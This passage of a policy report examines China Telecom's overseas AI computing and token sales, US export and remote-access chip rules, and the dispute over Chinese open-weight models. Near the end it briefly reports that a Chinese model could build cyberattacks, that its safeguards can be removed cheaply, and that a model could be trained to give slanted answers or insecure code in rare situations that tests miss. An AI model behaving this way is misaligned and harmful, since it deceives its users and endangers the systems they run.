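| Loss of Section 214 authority | October 2021 | In force | Ends licensed telecoms services only |
| Military-company lists | Defense list updated June 2026 | In force | Limit Pentagon contracts and US investment |
| Ban on direct access to phone numbers | November 2026 | Adopted | Little direct effect |
| Interconnection ban | April 2026 | Proposed | Could cut network links to servers |
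| Powers to remove equipment | August 2026 | House committee recommendation | Could close US sites |
| Digital Infrastructure Act | Not yet law | Bill | Would ban such carriers from selling cloud services |

The Digital Infrastructure Act is the only one of these measures aimed directly at cloud sales. It would cover sales that the FCC can't easily restrict, because it wouldn't depend on treating a cloud as a telecoms service.

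### Canada and Europe

Canada has forced out one Chinese state carrier, China Mobile, but doesn't appear to have taken similar action against China Telecom. In August 2021 the federal cabinet ordered China Mobile to sell or wind up its Canadian subsidiary under the Investment Canada Act, which allows the government to undo foreign investments on national security grounds. The Federal Court later refused to suspend the order. The cabinet could use the same law against a China Telecom business in Vancouver, where Tianyi said in 2024 that it had AI servers.

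The European Union has concentrated on the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. In 2023 the European Commission backed member states that had restricted the two companies in 5G networks. In January 2026 it proposed a law that would let the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers across critical sectors. Those suppliers could eventually include a Chinese cloud provider.

For now, European data law is the more immediate obstacle. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to protect non-personal data held in the EU from unlawful access by foreign governments. Personal data has been under stricter rules for longer. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could remotely access European users' data and the company hadn't shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. TikTok appealed. If the commission's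 reasoning stands, storing personal data on a Tianyi server in Europe won't by itself satisfy EU law when engineers in China can log in, and both the provider and its European customer could be liable.

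## Selling AI computing and Chinese models abroad

For some of its newest AI services, China Telecom processes foreign customers' data in China and sends back the results. It also rents out AI servers abroad, some of which may mainly serve customers in mainland China. Company publicity presents both as "going global", but the location of the chips largely determines which US export rules apply, and the location of the data affects who can access it.

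### Three arrangements

In a local service, the chips and the customer are both outside the mainland. A film studio in Kuala Lumpur might rent a Tianyi server in Malaysia, and its footage could stay in the country.

In offshore computing, the chips are abroad but the customer is in mainland China. A Shanghai developer might send training data to a server in Singapore and bring the finished model back. Developers usually do this to use US chips that they can't easily buy in China.

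China Telecom uses the phrase "external data, China computing" for serving foreign customers from chips in China. A shop in Jakarta might send its customers' questions to a model in Guangdong and get answers back a few seconds later. This arrangement raises the intelligence-law problem most directly because the data enters China.

The public evidence for the servers abroad is thin and comes from the September 2024 article in which Tianyi Cloud named Hong Kong, Vancouver, Singapore and Malaysia as places with AI servers for rent. These are "bare-metal" servers, meaning that a customer rents a whole physical machine, including its AI chips, and doesn't share it. That suits training large models, which keeps many chips busy for weeks. Tianyi also suggested using the servers for video and animation.

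The article also lists Hainan, a Chinese province with special trade rules, but a server there is not abroad.

Tianyi said it supplied this computing to "regional customers" over private lines, which are circuits reserved for one customer. The phrase "regional customers" could describe a Malaysian firm using a server in Malaysia or a firm in Hainan using a server in Singapore, which would be offshore computing. Tianyi did not disclose the chips, the number of servers or the customers' nationality, so the statement does not show how much of the business is local or whether it needed US export licences.

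### Why 118 EFLOPS is not overseas capacity

The largest computing figure in China Telecom's international publicity provides little information about any of these servers. At the Bangkok summit, the company said its Xirang platform had more than 118 EFLOPS "under unified management", according to Media OutReach Newswire. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, roughly what 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. China Telecom doesn't say which precision it used, and the same chips would produce a higher figure at a lower precision.

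Xirang schedules work on other companies' machines as well as Tianyi's. In March 2025 Tianyi had 22 EFLOPS of its own and had connected 27 EFLOPS belonging to partners, about 55% of the total, according to Tianyi Cloud's *相约巴塞罗那,天翼云亮相2025年世界移动通信大会* (2025). Tianyi can send jobs to the partners' chips, but the partners own those chips and may already be using them.

The sites Tianyi listed at the time were all in China. They included two clusters of about 10,000 chips each, in the Beijing region and the Yangtze delta; centres in provinces with plentiful clean power; and small sites in more than 280 cities. The company doesn't seem to have published a newer split between its own computing and the rest. If the shares stayed the same, about 53 of the 118 EFLOPS would be its own, probably nearly all of it in China.

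### The AI Going Global Plan

China Telecom launched the "OneGrowth AI Going Global Plan" at a conference in Guangzhou on 4 December 2026. The plan extends the OneGrowth partnership programme to AI and has four layers, according to Media OutReach Newswire.

The bottom layer is computing. The company lists three "paths" for it: domestic computing power, domestic "token factories" and "external data, China computing". A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, and a token factory is a data centre that runs models and sells their output. All three appear to use machines in China. Ning (2026) reported in *中国电信的“Token 账本”* that Chen Kai, a deputy general manager of CTG, summed up the approach as keeping computing in China while services go abroad.

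China Telecom had already opened a cluster for this purpose on 13 November. It uses Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and reaches Southeast Asia by submarine cable. The AI data centre in Hong Kong opened three days after the plan's launch. The company is therefore still adding computing outside the mainland, but the plan depends much more on computing inside it.

At the next layer, the company sells access to models through XingChen TokenHub, a single gateway to many models. It calls the gateway a "two-way channel" through which foreign customers would reach Chinese models and, presumably, Chinese customers would reach foreign ones. The company doesn't name the foreign models, and US developers may not agree to take part.

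The next layer up is applications. The main one is TeleAgent, an AI agent that carries out office tasks, whose overseas edition is due first in Asia-Pacific. The layer also includes AI Flow, a technology for sending video over weak connections, and encrypted networks designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The top layer consists of platforms for running whole operations: AI Studio for companies abroad, a video network that China Telecom wants to run with foreign carriers, and services for drones and other low-flying aircraft. Several of these products have little to do with exporting tokens.

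China Telecom plans to share the income. Under Chen's proposals, model developers would receive a share each time a customer used their model through TokenHub, foreign carriers and industrial parks would share revenue from joint operations, and resellers would earn commissions. Tianyi Cloud would provide the common entry point and the computing.

Chinese local governments are backing the same trade. In April the port city of Shantou tested the whole process, from receiving a foreign request to delivering the answer abroad, according to *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (Cheng, 2026). Shanghai's Lingang zone is meant to become a global hub for token exports, according to *Shanghai FTZ's Lingang Special Area to Become Global Hub for Token Services Export* (Yi, 2026).

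Foreign sales may still be small. Ning gives TokenHub's totals as more than 140 models, 70,000 customers and 200 trillion tokens, but doesn't separate out foreign use. (The Bangkok release a month earlier put the number of models at more than 170, so the two probably count differently.) China Telecom as a whole handled over 120 trillion tokens in October. TeleAgent alone uses about 3 trillion a day, which would be roughly three-quarters of that monthly total. Its overseas edition had not yet launched when the company spoke in Bangkok.

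### One request, from Jakarta and back

China Telecom hasn't published the exact route a foreign request takes. Xinhua's *中国电信推出Token经营统一量纲“天翼词元”* (2026) describes the domestic service, which gives a good outline.

Suppose the shop in Jakarta wants a model to answer a customer's complaint. Its software sends the text to TokenHub's address with an API key, a code that identifies the paying account. TokenHub checks the key and, unless the shop has specified a model, picks the one it rates as the best value for the task. It passes the text to a server running that model, which splits the text into tokens and writes the reply one token at a time. The reply returns to the shop through TokenHub.

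TokenHub then charges for both the input tokens the model processes and the output tokens it generates. The domestic service converts both into a common unit because models differ in price. One thousand units cost 9.9 yuan a month and cover either 1.25 million input tokens or 357,000 output tokens on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

The gateway can normally read the prompts it handles, as any server can, and it may keep a copy. China Telecom's Jiangsu branch runs a separate TokenHub that can reuse stored answers to similar questions, scan content for prohibited material and keep encrypted audit logs for at least 180 days, according to *江苏电信发布智云TokenHub一站式融合Token服务平台* (2026). These features can help a company control its spending or investigate a fault. But if the shop in Jakarta used a service with the same features, a Chinese state company might hold its customers' complaints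 for six months. The XingChen platform may keep less, so a foreign buyer should ask about its logs before signing.

Chinese law makes it fairly easy to send personal data collected abroad back out of China after processing. Since March 2024 it has exempted such data from the usual export procedures if the company only processes it in China and adds no Chinese personal data or "important data". The law in the customer's country may be much stricter, as the TikTok fine in Ireland showed.

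Distance is hardly an obstacle to sending text. If a token takes four bytes, a billion tokens come to 4 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second line could carry in 32 seconds. Sending data between Guangdong and Southeast Asia adds perhaps 50 milliseconds to each request, while the model may take several seconds to generate its reply.

In May 2026 China Telecom was selling 150 million tokens for 299.9 yuan at home, according to TechNode's *China Telecom launches trial AI token subscription plans* (2026). At that rate a billion tokens, or 4 gigabytes of data, would bring in about 2,000 yuan. This is far more than the company could charge for 4 gigabytes of ordinary traffic, which explains why a carrier would be interested in selling tokens.

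Training a model requires moving much more data. Sending a 100-terabyte data set over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about 22 hours at full speed. A customer could accept that for a job lasting weeks, but would need an expensive line and have to hand over the whole data set. Many customers would rather train near their data and buy only tokens from China.

### What US export rules reach

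The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced AI chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to its site in another country. BIS restated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The requirement therefore covers chips for Tianyi servers in Vancouver or Singapore.

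The servers of 2024 didn't necessarily break the rules. They may contain less powerful chips or chips that Tianyi installed before November 2023, or their supplier may have had a licence. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance also lets "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using chips they already have "until further notice", though BIS doesn't define "bona fide".

Licences for shipments to China itself became easier to get in January 2026, when BIS began to judge applications for some older Nvidia chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must still screen remote users, and the exporter must list any remote users in China and several other countries. The US treats Hong Kong as part of China under these rules, so advanced US chips for the new centre in Tseung Kwan O would need licences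 too.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could legally rent one in Malaysia, because BIS did not consider providing computing power remotely to be an export. BIS had taken this view in 2009 and again in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through another company, according to an earlier 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which called for controls on such access.

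The US Bureau of Industry and Security largely closed this route on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Switching chips already abroad to this use also requires a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

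"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 H100s, or 0.75 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. ByteDance's reported fleet would be about a hundred times the limit, while a customer renting ten eight-chip servers would be far below it. But BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. So a company that pools many sites under one scheduler, as Tianyi does at home, would find it harder to stay under the limit.

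Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule is interim and BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so the threshold could still change.

It also puts pressure on host countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS may consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US control system. Thailand can still accept a Chinese cloud, but it now has a strong reason to check whose chips the cloud runs on and who uses them. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over Chinese and local rivals in the Southeast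 Asian markets where China Telecom is looking for partners.

| US rule on advanced chips | Local service | Offshore computing | External data, China computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for exports to China-headquartered companies | Applies to Tianyi's own servers | Applies to Tianyi's own servers | Applies to US chips |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Applies above the threshold if the customers have Chinese parents | Main target, above the threshold | Little effect on sales to foreign firms |
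| Host-country licences, November 2026 | Apply in the five countries | Apply in the five countries | Don't apply |

The remote-access rule could affect more of the local business than its purpose suggests. BIS goes by where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and many of China Telecom's customers abroad seem to be subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The rule would probably also cover a Singaporean data centre that rented enough chips to China Telecom itself, even if China Telecom resold the computing to a Thai firm.

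These rules have the least effect on a service that runs on Huawei chips in China, which gives China Telecom another reason to sell tokens from there. But BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips without the agency's permission could break US rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. It isn't clear whether a foreign customer who buys tokens generated on a chip is "using" that chip.

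### The dispute over Chinese models

Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, but they don't stop foreigners from using Chinese models. In the US, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China want to discourage this use. Their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which spread through small American carriers because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace that equipment.

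The committees are concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that a model is harder to remove than a radio mast because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and say that state support keeps prices low until customers depend on the technology. They cite new licences that make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

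Their most serious evidence is an American AI developer's report in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as an American model that its developer had held back as too dangerous five months earlier. Anyone with the Zhipu model's weights can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

The best reply to the committees is that a company can run an open-weight Chinese model without a Chinese cloud. It needn't send any prompts to China, and nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy it has already downloaded. One of the committees' own examples is Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the committees' findings. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash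 had paid a Chinese developer. Running a Chinese model this way exposes much less data than sending prompts to an American model through TokenHub would.

The reply is weaker on the model's own behaviour. A developer could train a model to give slanted answers or write insecure code in rare situations, and the committees are right that ordinary tests might miss this. A company that has the weights can run more tests and retrain the model, but it can't prove that nothing is hidden. Future versions may also come with worse terms, or without published weights.

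The hacking evidence supports better defences, but it is a poor argument against Airbnb's use of Qwen because attackers can download the same weights whether or not American companies use them. The committees also concede that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that can compete on price and performance, and their first recommendation is to develop one. Until American developers build it, a ban would leave many companies paying more or using a weaker model.

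Open weights are also a problem for China Telecom, because other companies can sell the same models. A bank in Bangkok that wants to use GLM can run it on its own machines or rent it from a Thai data centre. To win that bank's business, China Telecom has to offer a lower price or an easier service, and persuade the bank to send its prompts to China.
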